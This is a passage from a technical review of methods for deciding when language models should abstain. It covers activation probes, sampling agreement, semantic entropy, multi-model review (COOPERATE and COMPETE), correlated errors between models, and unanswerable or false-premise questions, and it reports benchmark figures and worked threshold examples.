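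*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) compared several detectors that use a model's activations. Within a dataset, plain linear classifiers often matched or beat more elaborate methods. On other datasets, every method performed substantially worse, even when moving between question answering tasks with similar structure. The paper suggests that the detectors fit artefacts of particular tasks. It's unclear why Orgad and colleagues saw better transfer among factual datasets, but using the target dataset to choose the layer and token may have helped.

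### The commit-abstain circuit on unseen datasets

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on a small set of internal components instead of a whole layer. Just before a model started its response, they compared the highest score of any token that would begin an ordinary answer with the highest score among 17 tokens that would begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately". The difference between these scores matched what the model did next in 97.6% of cases. They then switched components off in a controlled way and found that a median of 5.2% of each model's components had a clear causal influence on this difference. The detector is a small neural network trained on the separate contributions of these components.

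The main results come from training and testing the network on different halves of the same three datasets, so they don't measure transfer to new ones. Averaged over ten models, the network's decision about whether to answer was correct 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the model's own preference. The researchers also applied the trained network, without further tuning, to two new datasets, HotpotQA and SelfAware. With two larger models included, it improved on the model's own preference in all 24 combinations of model and dataset. The average gain was 6.9 percentage points, down from 12.2 on the original datasets.

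The smaller gain on the unseen datasets overstates how much less the network helped, because the models already made fewer mistakes there. The network removed about 40% of wrong decisions on familiar data and about 30% on unseen data. The shift was also mild, because the unseen questions resembled the training data. SelfAware, like the training dataset KUQ, contains questions with no definitive answer. The altered HotpotQA questions lack the passages needed for several steps of reasoning, much like those in MuSiQue, another training dataset.

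This test usefully measures the accuracy of decisions at a threshold set on the training data, so the results would have shown a failure of the threshold to carry over, which AUROC would not have shown. However, the network predicts only whether a question can be answered at all. Nguyen and colleagues explicitly leave out wrong answers to answerable questions, which are the errors that P(IK) and the other probes are meant to predict.

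### Choosing a threshold when only the ranking carries over

The arithmetic and coding results both show a ranking that survived a change of task while the probabilities went wrong. A simple way for this to happen is that every score moves in the same direction. Suppose a score is accurate on familiar questions, but on a new task its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), shift by 2 for every question. The order stays the same, so AUROC doesn't change. The table shows four equally large groups of questions, with made-up numbers:

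| True chance of being right | Score if shifted down | Score if shifted up |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.87 | 0.997 |
| 90% | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| 50% | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 20% | 0.03 | 0.65 |

A developer who wants a system to answer only when it has at least an 80% chance of being right sets the threshold at 0.8. With accurate scores, the system answers the top two groups, giving 50% coverage and 6% risk. If the scores shift down, it answers only the first group, and coverage falls to 25% with 2% risk. If they shift up, it answers three groups, and coverage rises to 75% with 21% risk.

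P(IK) trained on trivia was mostly underconfident, an error that withholds good answers but doesn't mislead anyone. Two of the three fine-tuned models were overconfident on code. Developers can't assume that errors will fall in the safer direction, because changing the training tasks in the 2022 experiment reversed the direction on GSM8k.

When a system serves only the new task, moving the threshold is enough. In the example, the intended decisions are restored by a cutoff of 0.5 if the scores shifted down, or 0.95 if they shifted up. A uniform shift is a single number, so estimating it should take far fewer labels than training a new predictor.

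A shift that affects only some of the questions also makes the ranking worse, as in the earlier example with a familiar and an unfamiliar domain, and moving the cutoff doesn't fix it. Kadavath and colleagues' table reports AUROC separately for each task, so the 0.928 on arithmetic doesn't measure how well P(IK) would rank a mix of arithmetic and trivia questions.

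## Asking the same model or other models whether an answer is right

Probes and fine-tuned confidence scores learn from graded answers, and what they learn may not hold in a new domain. Other abstention rules use only the text that language models write. A developer can ask the model to judge its own answer, count how many of several sampled answers agree, or have other models review the answer. These rules have no trained part that could go out of date, and they work for models available only through an API. But developers still have to choose a threshold or a prompt, and models can agree on a wrong answer.

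### Counting how often a model gives the same answer

Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, compared four confidence scores for PaLM, a Google language model that answered from memory. The first is likelihood, the probability of the text that the model wrote. The second is self-verification, a version of P(True) in which the prompt also lists ten sampled answers. The other two only count answers:

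- Sampling repetition is the share of the ten samples that match the model's top answer.
- Sampling diversity is 1 minus the number of different answers divided by the number of samples.

Some of the questions, those in AmbigQA, were ambiguous. For example, the answer to "Where does the new fallout game take place?" depends on which game is meant. For these questions, PaLM first wrote a more specific version and then answered it. An answer counted as right if it was correct under any of the listed interpretations. The table shows coverage at 80% accuracy. Flan-PaLM is a version of PaLM trained to follow instructions.

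| Confidence score | Natural Questions, clear questions only | TriviaQA | AmbigQA | AmbigQA, Flan-PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 44.2% | 87.6% | 17.4% | 27.3% |
| Self-verification | 9.0% | 81.8% | – | – |
| Sampling diversity | 44.8% | 88.1% | 16.1% | 28.1% |
| Sampling repetition | 45.4% | 88.1% | 26.2% | 52.9% |

On clear questions, repetition had almost no advantage over likelihood, which needs no extra samples, but it was far better on ambiguous questions. This may be partly because likelihood covers the rewritten question as well as the answer, while repetition compares only the final answers. Flan-PaLM's coverage was twice PaLM's because its answers were more accurate. Repetition's AUROC was slightly lower for Flan-PaLM (0.794) than for PaLM (0.821).

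The number of samples also matters more on ambiguous questions. Using three samples instead of ten reduced coverage from 26.2% to 16.7% on AmbigQA, but only from 45.4% to 43.3% on the clear questions. Using five samples recovered most of the loss on AmbigQA.

Agreement between samples is weak evidence of why a model is unsure. Cole and colleagues' best method for identifying ambiguous questions was right 58% of the time on a set where 53% of the questions were ambiguous. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) also finds that uncertainty about the answer doesn't show whether a question is answerable.

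### Grouping answers by meaning

Cole and colleagues counted two answers as the same only if their wording matched, apart from capitals and punctuation. Suppose a model's top answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" is "Canberra", and five samples give:

- "Canberra"
- "It's Canberra"
- "The city of Canberra"
- "Sydney"
- "It's Sydney"

By wording, only one sample in five matches the top answer. By meaning, three do.

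Semantic entropy starts by grouping the samples by meaning. A common test puts two answers in the same group if a model trained on natural language inference judges that each implies the other. The entropy is then −Σ p ln p, where p is each group's share of the samples. Here the shares are 0.6 and 0.4, so the semantic entropy is −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.67. It would be 0 if all five answers had the same meaning and ln 5 = 1.61 if all had different meanings. Without the grouping, the five answers above would get 1.61, as if the model had no preference among them.

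Semantic entropy can be a good filter for wrong answers. When Zhang and colleagues used it to withhold answers in their 2026 comparison, 84.6% of the withheld answers were wrong. But if all five samples had given the same wrong answer, "Sydney", semantic entropy would be 0 and the system would answer with full confidence.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, drew 15 samples per question and called an error self-consistent if every sample had the same meaning as the model's wrong top answer. Across Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common as models grew, while other errors became much rarer.

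They then measured how well several scores separated right answers from each kind of error, using four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two datasets, TriviaQA and the science questions of SciQ. The table gives the range of AUROC over the eight combinations:

| Confidence score | Errors that vary between samples | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
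| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

Semantic entropy fails on these errors partly because they were selected for showing no disagreement. The last row is more informative. On errors that vary, a probe trained on the other dataset did about as well as semantic entropy. On self-consistent errors, the transferred probe did better in all eight cases. A rule therefore isn't safer under domain shift just because it needs no fitting, at least when the shift is between two datasets of short factual questions.

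Tan and colleagues had a second language model read the first model's answer, trained a probe on the second model's activations and combined it with the first model's probe. On self-consistent errors, this raised the AUROC of the transferred probes by 5 to 10 points in every case.

### How COOPERATE and COMPETE work

Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain*, also brought in other models, but only through the text they write. In their first method, COOPERATE, models review an answer much as referees review a paper:

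1. The model answers the question.
2. Each reviewer reads the question and the answer and writes feedback on whether the answer is correct.
3. A judge model reads the answer and all the feedback, then chooses "true" or "false". If it chooses "false", the system abstains.

In one version, other language models review the answer. In the other, the answering model reviews its own answer three times, each time first writing a passage of factual, commonsense or mathematical knowledge about the question that it uses as context for the review. On MMLU, the judge's decision matched the majority of reviewers 84.2% of the time.

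COMPETE instead tests whether the model gives way when it meets a conflicting claim:

1. The model answers the question.
2. The system picks a different answer. For a multiple-choice question, this is a random option that the model did not choose.
3. A language model writes a paragraph of "knowledge" about that alternative.
4. The original model answers the question again with the paragraph in its prompt, along with an instruction that it may ignore irrelevant or wrong information.
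5. The system repeats this for three alternatives and abstains if the answer changes in most of them.

The idea is that a model that has learned that Australia's capital is Canberra will keep its answer after reading a paragraph about Sydney, while a model that guessed will switch. *Second Guess* (2026) is a related method that takes less compute and uses only one model. It adds the option "I don't know" to a multiple-choice question, asks the model again, and abstains if the answer changes.

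Feng and colleagues tested three models that were current at the time: Mistral-7B, LLaMA2-70B and ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). The four tasks were MMLU; Knowledge Crosswords, which requires combining several facts; HellaSwag, which tests common sense; and Propaganda, where the model names the persuasion technique used in a news article. They compared their methods with 11 others:

- three that set a threshold on token probabilities, rescaled token probabilities or a confidence that the model states in words
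- three that train something: a probe, a separate verifier model or the language model itself, through instruction tuning
- three prompts, which ask the model whether its answer is true, whether it needs more information, or whether an answer it wrote without seeing the options is among them
- two checks of consistency, one that adds a "none of the above" option and one that sets a threshold on agreement between five sampled lines of reasoning

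Their measure, abstain accuracy, is the share of questions on which the decision to answer or abstain was correct. It equals (A + D)/N, where A is the number of right answers given, D is the number of wrong answers withheld, and N is the number of questions.

### What the nine wins measure

The paper reports that COOPERATE and COMPETE beat all baselines in 9 of the 12 combinations of model and task, and that they improve abstain accuracy by up to 19.3%. The 19.3% must be a relative gain, because no combination improves by more than 15 percentage points. The nine wins are in reliable accuracy, which is the share of given answers that are right (1 minus risk). In abstain accuracy, however, some baseline beat both methods in at least five of the 12 combinations.

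Reliable accuracy ignores coverage, which the paper doesn't report directly. It can be worked out from another measure in the paper, effective reliability, which is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by N. If R is reliable accuracy, effective reliability equals coverage × (2R − 1). For ChatGPT on MMLU, this gives:

| Abstention rule | Reliable accuracy | Coverage |
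|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 77.4% | 77% |
| Agreement between lines of reasoning | 76.6% | 80% |
| Instruction tuning | 84.0% | 62% |
| COOPERATE, same model as reviewer | 84.1% | 64% |
| COOPERATE, other models as reviewers | 78.0% | 65% |
| COMPETE | 94.7% | 34% |

COMPETE's answers were the most reliable, but it answered less than half as many questions as the two threshold methods. Those methods might have been just as reliable if they had answered only the 34% of questions with the highest scores. At similar coverage, COOPERATE was as reliable as instruction tuning when the same model acted as reviewer, and clearly less reliable when other models did.

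On Knowledge Crosswords, COMPETE let ChatGPT answer only about 5% of the questions, although ChatGPT was right on about 59%. COMPETE therefore withheld more than nine-tenths of the right answers. A model may change an answer it knew because it follows whatever is in its prompt, and COMPETE can't distinguish this from changing a guess.

Another problem with abstain accuracy is that it depends on the model's accuracy on the dataset, although Feng and colleagues describe it as independent of this. A system that always answers has an abstain accuracy equal to the model's accuracy, and one that never answers gets 1 minus that accuracy. ChatGPT answered about 70% of the MMLU questions correctly, so answering every question would have scored about 0.70, compared with 0.60 for COMPETE.

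Some gains remain when coverage is taken into account. With LLaMA2-70B on HellaSwag, COOPERATE with other models had 70.0% reliable accuracy at 60% coverage, compared with 56.9% at 55% coverage for asking the model whether its answer was true. A threshold on stated confidence had higher reliable accuracy, at 94.4%, because it answered less than 4% of the questions.

Both methods also take a lot of computation. Asking a model to check its own answer takes two calls per question, and checking agreement between five lines of reasoning takes six. COOPERATE takes eight with the same model as reviewer, or two plus one for each outside reviewer. The paper lists COMPETE at two calls plus one for each of the other models, which seems to count a single challenge. With three alternatives, the steps above take seven calls (the first answer, three paragraphs and three second answers). Feng and colleagues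 argue that a few reviewers with 7 billion parameters would add little to the computation needed to run a far larger model.

### Rules built on one dataset and used on another

In Feng and colleagues' main comparison, the baselines that needed labelled questions used ones from the dataset they were tested on. This gave them an advantage over COOPERATE and COMPETE, which used no labels. In a separate test, Feng and colleagues instruction-tuned a model on labels from one dataset and tested it on another. They also used one model's training data to tune a different model. Abstain accuracy fell by up to 33.8%. They report this test only for instruction tuning, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a probability threshold or a trained verifier would have lost.

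It also doesn't show that the two new methods are safe. COMPETE has nothing that must transfer between domains, but its performance still depended on the subject. With Mistral-7B, its abstain accuracy ranged from 25% to 87.5% across the 57 subjects of MMLU. The extremes may be partly due to chance, since the 1,000 test questions average fewer than 18 per subject, and they also reflect how much the model knows about each subject. Even so, a developer who measured COMPETE on one subject would know little about how well it would work on another.

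Results can also depend on how the prompt is worded. Feng and colleagues reworded the prompts for COMPETE and for the self-reviewing version of COOPERATE three times each and called both methods relatively robust. On MMLU with Mistral-7B, however, every rewording had lower abstain accuracy than the original. COMPETE's reliable accuracy fell from 73.5% to between 65.5% and 69.8%. The strongest baseline reached 70.9%, so COMPETE beat it only with the original wording.

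The wording of a prompt can control how often a model abstains, as a threshold does. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested recent models that read both images and text, and found that a more extreme instruction to abstain raised a score for declining unanswerable questions from 1% to 41%. Having several models check the answer also increased abstention substantially, but reduced accuracy in every design tested.

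Developers who want to adjust coverage need a graded score, but the same threshold on that score can carry a different risk of error in each domain. Feng and colleagues derived a graded score from COMPETE by averaging the model's probabilities for switching its answer. With Mistral-7B, the score's calibration error was 0.19 on Propaganda and 0.45 on MMLU. Counting samples has a milder version of the problem, so the risk under a rule such as "answer if eight of ten samples agree" can also vary by domain. In Cole and colleagues' results, the average gap between sampling repetition and accuracy was 0.05 on TriviaQA, 0.10 on clear Natural Questions and 0.12 on AmbigQA.

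### How often models make the same mistake

Asking another model to check an answer helps only if the two models don't make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. For 71 models on one public leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. For 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

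Some wrong options are more tempting than others, which could lead models to agree on errors more often than random choice would predict. But this less easily explains why agreement was higher for models from the same company or with the same architecture, and, even after allowing for those factors, for pairs of more accurate models. Replacing weak reviewers with strong ones may therefore make the reviewers' mistakes more alike. Kim and colleagues also simulated judges that mark an answer right if it matches their own. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked their shared errors as right.

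Newer models also tend to choose the same wrong answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on 305 multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, though Kim and colleagues may have calculated their figures differently. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right on 90.5%.

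Manrique and colleagues conclude that reliability won't come from consensus. Their results support this for voting, where the system must always answer, but the same votes could also be used to decide when to abstain. All 15 models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on 5. A system that answered only when the models were unanimous would have had at most 5% risk, at a coverage of 31% to 33%. It would also have withheld about two-thirds of the answers Gemini got right, and it is unknown whether it would beat Gemini with a confidence threshold.

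Models also share errors when they predict future events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction, but this applies to people too.

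Tan and colleagues report a much lower figure than Kim and colleagues. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. The difference has at least two causes. Free-form questions allow many more wrong answers than multiple-choice questions. Tan and colleagues also count all of the first model's errors, including those on questions that the second model gets right, whereas Kim and colleagues count only questions that both models get wrong. For example, if the second model correctly answers 70% of the questions that the first model gets wrong, and repeats the first model's error on 60% of the rest, it repeats only 18% of the first model's errors.

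The share of all errors is the more relevant number for a reviewer, and it suggests that a second model can catch many confident mistakes on factual questions. It is probably optimistic, though, because a model may accept a wrong answer that it would never have written itself.

### Disagreement as a confidence score in 2026

In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) combined agreement within a model and agreement between models in one score. They measured the similarity in meaning between each answer from the main model and each answer from a group of models of about the same size, then subtracted the average from 1. If the main model gives "Sydney" every time and the others give "Canberra", the score shows high uncertainty, even though the main model's own answers all agree. If every model gives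 "Sydney", the score shows no uncertainty.

To keep compute comparable, the experiment compared two samples from each of five models with ten samples from one. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the ten tasks included trivia, mathematics, translation and summarizing. The combined score improved both AUROC and selective answering. Disagreement between models was most useful where the main model's own answers agreed most, which is where semantic entropy fails. It also worked best on tasks with a single correct answer, since two summaries of an article, for example, can differ without either being wrong.

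Another method asks a single strong model the same question in two ways and abstains if the final answers differ. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on nine models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 1,433 questions that require several facts. Each model answered once directly and once through a series of smaller questions, such as which countries founded the European Union, what their capitals are, and which of those is furthest north. The method needs no threshold, and the paper reports that it detected errors better than standard uncertainty scores.

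The smaller questions made weaker models more accurate but did little for the accuracy of the strongest ones, where they mainly helped reveal errors. As evidence, Madhwal and colleagues divide the number of correct direct answers that the second method confirmed by the number it contradicted. This ratio was above 50 in some cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro but close to or below 1 for many of the smallest models. At a ratio of 1, the rule discards half of the correct answers. But a high ratio doesn't show that confirmed answers are usually correct, because a model that always repeated itself would have an infinite ratio regardless of its accuracy.

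The test also made the method look easier to use than it is. The researchers checked by hand how each question was broken into smaller ones, so a disagreement could come only from missing knowledge or a mistake in following the steps. A deployed system would have to write its own breakdowns, and a bad one could make it abstain on a question it had answered correctly.

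## Unanswerable, false-premise and unknown questions as separate reasons to abstain

Nearly all the abstention rules so far are designed to predict whether a particular model will get a question wrong. But some questions have no good direct answer, however capable the model is, and a rule that predicts a model's mistakes well may miss them.

### Five reasons to decline

| Reason | Example | What the right response depends on | A useful response |
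|---|---|---|---|
| The passage lacks the answer | "What architecture type came after Early Gothic?", with a passage that stops at Early Gothic | The question and the passage | Point out that the passage doesn't cover it |
| The question has a false premise | "Why did Australia move its capital from Canberra to Sydney?" | The question | Correct the premise |
| This model lacks the answer | "Which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?" | The model | Look it up, or decline |
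| Nobody knows the answer | "What will be the top performing stock in 10 years?" | The question | Explain why nobody knows |
| The question is underspecified | "What is the exact weight of a watermelon?" | The question | Ask which watermelon |

The architecture question comes from SQuAD 2.0, a version of SQuAD with unanswerable questions, and the rodeo question comes from the P(IK) experiment. The stock and watermelon questions come from KUQ, the dataset of "known unknowns" in *Knowledge of Knowledge* (Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues, 2023).

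The right response depends on the model only for the rodeo question. A model that has learnt the answer should give it, and so should a weaker model with access to the right Wikipedia article. The other four questions call for the same response from every model, with some qualifications. If a system may use its memory as well as the passage, a model that can name what followed Early Gothic should answer. The stock question will be answerable in ten years. Every model should correct a false premise, but it can do so only if it can recognise that Canberra is still the capital.

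Researchers classify these questions differently. KUQ includes questions with false assumptions and ambiguous questions among its six kinds of unknown question. *AbstentionBench* (2025) has its own six categories, including one for questions whose answers may have changed since the model was trained.

### Missing answers in SQuAD 2.0

Crowdworkers wrote SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions to look answerable. The questions mention things in the passage, and the passage contains a plausible wrong answer. Kamath and colleagues used the dataset to test whether detecting that a passage lacks the answer and predicting a model's errors are related tasks.

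They first repeated their main experiment, in which every passage contains the answer, with BERT trained on SQuAD 2.0 instead of the original SQuAD. If learning to recognize when a passage lacks the answer made confidence scores more reliable in general, AURC should have fallen, but it hardly changed. The calibrator's AURC fell from 18.47 to 18.38, and MaxProb's rose from 20.54 to 20.81.

They then tested the reverse, treating a question as unanswerable whenever the confidence score was below a threshold. The test score counts right answers to answerable questions and refusals of unanswerable ones. On 4,000 SQuAD 2.0 questions, the calibrator scored 54.0 and MaxProb 53.1, while always guessing the majority class scored 48.9. These scores are low even though the researchers chose the threshold that maximized them. If 48.9 is the score for refusing every question, a perfect detector would have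 scored about 90, given BERT's 81% accuracy on ordinary SQuAD questions. The calibrator achieved only about an eighth of that possible improvement.

Kamath and colleagues explain that deciding when to abstain under domain shift differs from detecting unanswerable questions. A model can still answer many questions from a new dataset even though they look unfamiliar, whereas a model trained on the original SQuAD gets all of SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions wrong even though they look familiar.

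Zhang and colleagues tested their 2021 calibrators, which also use an embedding of the text, on 2,000 questions from SQuAD 2.0. They trained one set of calibrators on 6,000 answerable questions from six datasets and another on SQuAD 2.0 itself:

| Features | AUROC, trained on answerable questions | AUROC, trained on SQuAD 2.0 | Coverage at 80% accuracy, trained on answerable questions | Coverage at 80% accuracy, trained on SQuAD 2.0 |
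|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older features | 56.5 | 59.2 | 29.6% | 31.7% |
| Embedding | 57.4 | 61.1 | 30.7% | 33.8% |
| Embedding and older features | 58.3 | 61.9 | 31.6% | 34.2% |
| The same, with reworded question | 60.4 | 64.3 | 32.9% | 35.9% |

The best calibrator trained on answerable questions had an AUROC of 60.4, well below the 68.8 and 72.1 that similar calibrators reached on unseen datasets where every question had an answer. The lack of unanswerable questions in training explains only part of this weakness, because calibrators trained on SQuAD 2.0, which includes such questions, reached at most 64.3. The calibrators' features evidently contain little information about whether a passage answers a question.

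The coverage figures look too high for such weak rankings. About half of SQuAD 2.0's test questions are unanswerable, so BERT could be right on only about 41% of the test set. Selecting a third of the set at 80% accuracy would normally require an AUROC above 75. Comparisons within each column are more reliable than the coverage figures.

### Confidence on questions that nobody can answer

Language models answer almost any question, so it would be useful if low confidence signaled a bad one. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner tested whether it does, using five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. The questions came from SelfAware, whose unanswerable questions include "Did we invent math or discover it?" Wagner sorted the questions into those the model got right, those it got wrong, and those with no answer.

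A classifier trained on two measures of output confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.84, but separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.67. On a standardized scale, one model's average confidence was 0.77 for right answers, −0.23 for wrong answers and −0.05 for unanswerable questions. Its confidence was therefore about as low on unanswerable questions as on its ordinary mistakes.

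The low AUROC overstates the problem for a system that only has to decide whether to answer. The models got 58% to 72% of the answerable questions wrong, and their low confidence on those questions made answerable and unanswerable questions hard to separate. A confidence threshold would still withhold many responses to unanswerable questions, along with the wrong answers to answerable ones. But the system couldn't use that threshold to decide whether to look something up or explain that nobody knows.

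Probes on the models' activations separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99. But a classifier given only the set of words in each question reached 0.87, so much of the probes' success may come from the distinctive wording of SelfAware's unanswerable questions.

### Confidence on false premises

Wagner's other dataset, CREPE, gives fewer clues of this kind. Its questions all come from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and about a quarter of them rest on a false premise. He took 500 with a false premise and 500 without:

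| Score | AUROC for detecting false premises, range over five models |
|---|---|
| Answer confidence | 0.49–0.58 |
| P(True) | 0.54–0.58 |
| P(IK), obtained by asking the model | 0.54–0.66 |
| Asking whether the question's premises are sound | 0.43–0.67 |
| Words in the question | 0.59 |
| Probe trained on CREPE | 0.69–0.73 |
| Probe trained on SelfAware | 0.65–0.70 |

Low confidence hardly flags these questions, and probes do better. Some of what probes learn from unanswerable questions in SelfAware transfers to false-premise questions, but their performance is no longer near-perfect.

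Confidence did help detect one kind of false premise. When Wagner asked Gemma 2 2B factual questions about invented countries, the model's confidence separated them from questions about real countries with an AUROC of 0.90. Its confidence seems to drop when a name is unfamiliar, but not when a question contains a false claim about familiar things.

However, not every model reliably declines questions that contain invented names. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested an on-device language model with 110 false-premise questions, such as questions about the properties of something that doesn't exist. The model made up an answer to 69.1% of them, at least 42 percentage points more than each of three comparable models. It declined the other 30.9%, compared with only 0.7% of 150 answerable questions, so it recognized some of the false premises. On ordinary factual questions, its confidence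 was close to 100% almost regardless of accuracy, so a confidence threshold would do little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

Prompting a model to look for false premises can make it challenge too many sound questions. In Wagner's further test on CREPE, Llama-3.1-8B challenged none of the 120 false-premise questions when given an ordinary prompt. When the prompt asked it to point out false assumptions, it challenged 74% of them, but also 57% of sound questions. One of these false challenges was that Neosporin is not an antibiotic. Using that prompt only on questions flagged by a probe reduced false challenges to 14% of sound questions, but the model then challenged only 42% of the false premises.

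With equal numbers of sound and false-premise questions, these figures mean that 75% of the probe-guided challenges were justified, compared with 56% when the model always received the instruction. On the forum, where only a quarter of questions have a false premise, the same rates would make 50% and 30% of the challenges justified, respectively. The instruction therefore leads to a larger share of unjustified challenges in a domain where most questions are sound.

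A model may also know that a claim is false and still go along with it. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) tested models on false claims while varying how strongly the question took each claim for granted. With reasoning turned off, GPT-OSS 20B was accurate 72.7% of the time at the weakest level but only 15.5% at the strongest. A medium amount of reasoning raised these figures to 78.8% and 29.6%. Stronger wording doesn't remove knowledge from a model, so a better estimate of what the model knows would not fully solve this problem.

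*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) found a similar divide between missing and false information. Models that notice when a problem lacks necessary information can still accept an unsupported premise if it helps them reach an answer, but they don't adopt an equally unsupported premise that doesn't help. The paper also cites a 2021 finding that about 21% of naturally occurring unanswerable questions contain unverifiable presuppositions, so one question can give more than one reason to abstain.

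### From known unknowns to missing information

In 2023, Amayuelas and colleagues tested how well language models that are now old could recognize unknown questions. They measured F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged questions that really are unknown) and recall (the share of unknown questions that the model flags). On KUQ, GPT-4 scored 0.762 and the chat version of Llama-2 13B scored 0.545. Fine-tuning on KUQ raised the Llama model's score to 0.788 on that dataset and from 0.469 to 0.739 on SelfAware. But the fine-tuned models became slightly less accurate on questions with known answers.

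The improvement on SelfAware could partly reflect similar wording. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) found that a classifier based only on words transferred between KUQ and SelfAware with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.91. Both datasets take their answerable questions from existing factual datasets and add separately written unanswerable ones, which often sound different. Their paper has the same title, *Knowing When Not to Answer*, as a different paper about models that read images.

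Kamiński and colleagues trained probes on six open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters, using two datasets for each of three kinds of unanswerable question. The first kind is mathematics problems that lack a necessary quantity, the second is questions whose passages lack the answer (SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue), and the third is known unknowns (SelfAware and KUQ).

| Transfer of the probe | AUROC, range over six models |
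|---|---|
| Between the two mathematics datasets | 0.77–0.97 |
| Between SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue | 0.77–0.90 |
| Between mathematics and SQuAD 2.0 | 0.38–0.94 |
| From SelfAware to SUM, a mathematics dataset | 0.46–0.57 |
| From SelfAware to SUM, after removing information that words alone could predict | 0.53–0.80 |

The probes consistently transferred between datasets where the reason for abstaining was the same. A probe with an AUROC of about 0.995 on SelfAware was close to chance on mathematics problems with missing information.

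The SelfAware probe's failure to transfer to mathematics could mean that models represent the two reasons separately, or that the probe learnt to recognize a style of question. After the researchers removed the information that words alone could predict, transfer to mathematics improved in every model and exceeded 0.65 in three of the six. They therefore regard it as unresolved whether the representations are separate. Whatever its cause, the ordinary probe's failure still matters to a developer who wants to use one.

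A probe that detects one reason to abstain can fail to detect the same reason in another setting. The researchers tested four of the models on conversations in which the user revealed one detail of a task at a time. In three of these models, probes trained on single questions had AUROCs of 0.20 to 0.55 at the layers where they normally worked best. The probes classified the user's information as sufficient one or two turns too early in 74% to 98% of conversations.

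### Blaming the question or the model's own limits

A model can also recognize that it shouldn't answer but give the wrong reason. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, let 18 models answer a question, declare the question ambiguous or incomplete, or declare it beyond their abilities. One set of questions tested knowledge and the other mathematical reasoning. The researchers scored how well models identified flawed questions and how well they identified their own limits, using F1 as a percentage:

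| Model | Flawed questions, knowledge | Own limits, knowledge | Flawed questions, reasoning | Own limits, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.0 | 29.0 | 57.6 | 70.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 69.8 | 48.9 | 60.2 | 89.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.2 | 67.4 | 82.5 | 86.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, without thinking | 69.8 | 4.0 | 73.1 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-235B, with thinking | 67.9 | 40.5 | 68.1 | 0.0 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that models can recognize flawed questions but struggle to recognize their own limits. The scores for flawed questions are less impressive than they look, because the calculation uses only the flawed questions and the answerable ones that the model failed, and gives the two groups equal weight. A model that labeled all of these questions flawed would have perfect recall and 50% precision, for an F1 of 66.7. On knowledge questions, Qwen3-8B scored 69.8 for recognizing flawed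 questions and 4.0 for recognizing its own limits, which is close to what such a model would get.

The imbalance also depends on the domain. Gemini 3 Flash was much better at identifying flawed questions than its own limits in the knowledge tasks, but better at identifying its own limits in the reasoning tasks. A developer who measured only one domain would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

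### When a new domain brings different reasons

A new domain may have harder questions, and it may also have a different mix of reasons to abstain. Suppose a developer tunes a confidence threshold on a quiz site where every question is sound. The model gets 80 of 100 questions right. The threshold accepts 72 of the right answers and 4 of the 20 wrong ones, giving 76% coverage and about 5% risk.

The system then moves to a forum where a quarter of the questions have a false premise. The sound questions are no harder than before, and confidence is distributed in the same way on false-premise questions as on sound ones, which is close to what Wagner found on CREPE. If answering a false-premise question counts as an error, these made-up numbers give:

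| Forum questions | Asked | Answered | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, and the model would be right | 60 | 54 | 0 |
| Sound, and the model would be wrong | 15 | 3 | 3 |
| False premise | 25 | 19 | 19 |
| Total | 100 | 76 | 22 |

Coverage is still 76%, but risk has risen to 29%. The score ranks right and wrong answers to sound questions exactly as well as before, so neither coverage nor AUROC on sound questions would reveal the problem. A stricter threshold can't reduce the expected risk below 25%, because a quarter of the questions at every confidence level have a false premise.

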